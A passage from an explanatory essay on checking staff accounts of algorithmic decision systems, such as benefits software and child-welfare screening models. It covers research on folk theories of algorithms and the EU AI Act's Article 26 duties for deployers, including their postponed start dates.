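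Reinmund and colleagues list 11 challenges by when they arise, from gathering data to acting on the output. They drew on their own fieldwork, 22 studies of tools in use and workshops with 15 practitioners. Their "mismatched objectives" challenge corresponds to a poor prediction target, and "data inconsistencies" covers the changed blood test. "Insufficient causal information" is one kind of changed use, in which staff treat a list of predictive factors as a guide to which services would help. Several others, such as extra work for staff, can make a tool fail even when its output is correct.

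They also describe three ways such problems arise: design decisions, the limits of the technology, and improvisation by staff. They call this part of their work provisional, but it can help in choosing a remedy. If managers far from the work chose the wrong prediction target, retraining staff will not correct it.

### What users get wrong about algorithms

Researchers call the informal explanations people develop for systems they cannot see into "folk theories". According to *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of semi-autonomous vehicles, these theories are often technically inaccurate, but they help people feel in control and guide their actions.

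A theory can be wrong about the mechanism and still predict the result. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes a distinction between functional mental models, which concern how a person could use a system, and structural ones, which concern how it works. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that a mental model need not describe a system's internals, as long as it captures the behaviour of interest. In the benefits office, a caseworker might wrongly believe that the software suspects people of having a second job and still predict correctly which payments will stop.

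Popowski et al. add that folk theories can include beliefs about the motives of a system's builders. Staff who say "it's designed to save money" are offering such a theory. An investigator can test whether the errors mostly reduce people's payments, but this alone would not show what the designers intended.

People can also approve of a system without good reason. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) cites experiments in which users rated entirely random outputs as moderately accurate. In another, people were more satisfied with their news feed when they had controls that did nothing. A staff member's claim that a system is usually right, or that they know how to steer it, therefore needs checking as much as a complaint does.

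People may not notice what a system withholds. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) describes Facebook users who were surprised, and sometimes angry, when researchers showed them the posts missing from their feeds. Similarly, a nurse who sees only the patients a model has flagged cannot report the ones it missed.

*Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of how fans coordinate to influence algorithms, suggests that users' theories about an algorithm can become more reliable with repeated testing, although they are often not entirely accurate. Allegheny's screeners ran a similar kind of test when they bet on scores and compared results.

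Most of this research concerns ordinary users of social media and similar products. Trained staff may understand their systems better because they sometimes learn how their cases turned out. Researchers also have trouble establishing whether users' beliefs are correct. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) did not assess the accuracy of users' mental models because too little was publicly known about YouTube's system. An investigator inside an organisation can usually get the documents that outside researchers lack.

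### Two objections

The woman's case, recalculated from the manual, is enough to show that the software can stop a payment it should have continued. One caseworker's story cannot show how often a system fails, and nobody should redesign a system because of an unchecked story. But even an unchecked story is useful because it narrows the search. Without it, staff in the invented office would have had little reason to look for wages paid 28 days apart.

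Staff may make the opposite objection, that people with years of experience know when a decision is wrong and should not have to prove it. Their experience does have some value as evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline staff treated some cases as high risk although models trained to predict removal did not reflect that risk. The paper describes many studies in which statistical models predicted better than people, but notes that such studies usually assume the recorded outcome is exactly what the decision-maker cares about. A manager therefore cannot dismiss staff just by citing those studies.

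But De-Arteaga and colleagues do not treat experts as a gold standard either, and write that past decisions in such difficult fields are often mistaken. Testing also protects staff whose accounts are right, since a manager can dismiss "the caseworker feels it is unfair" much more easily than a count of 30 errors against 10.

### Who has to act

The software team can correct a coding fault, but whoever owns the policy must decide what to do about a poor rule or prediction target. Managers who are using an output for a new purpose must either stop or commission a system designed for that purpose. If conditions have changed, the people who maintain the system have to adjust it and check it again. Objections to intended behaviour should go to policymakers. If the account was mistaken, somebody should explain the test to the staff member who gave it, because they may otherwise stop reporting problems.

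Correcting the rule does not help people who have already lost money. The benefits office should use the log query to find everyone whose payment stopped after a month with two paydays, including those who never complained, and review their cases.

In the European Union, some of this will become a legal duty. The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer" and the organisation that develops it a "provider". The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do:

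- Monitor the system's operation, following the provider's instructions.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Suspend use if they have reason to consider that the system may present a risk as the Act defines it, even when staff follow the instructions, and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay.
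- Report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's November 2026 briefing, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

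A confirmed finding that a system wrongly cuts off people's income could well give a deployer reason to consider the system a risk. It is less clear whether an unchecked staff account would be enough. The Council of the EU's amending text (2026) provides for Commission guidelines on Article 26, and these guidelines could settle the question.

Article 26 does not require deployers to interview their staff. A deployer that only waits for reports may hear nothing. De Troya and colleagues warn that developers can then wrongly conclude that the system works well, when in fact caseworkers don't feel able to give feedback. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for some problems. The double payday happens only about once a year for each person, so six months of logs would contain no example for many of the people affected.

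According to the Council's text, a high-risk system already in use on the start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Software that only carries out rules written by people may not count as an AI system under the Act, in which case these duties would not apply to the invented benefits office.
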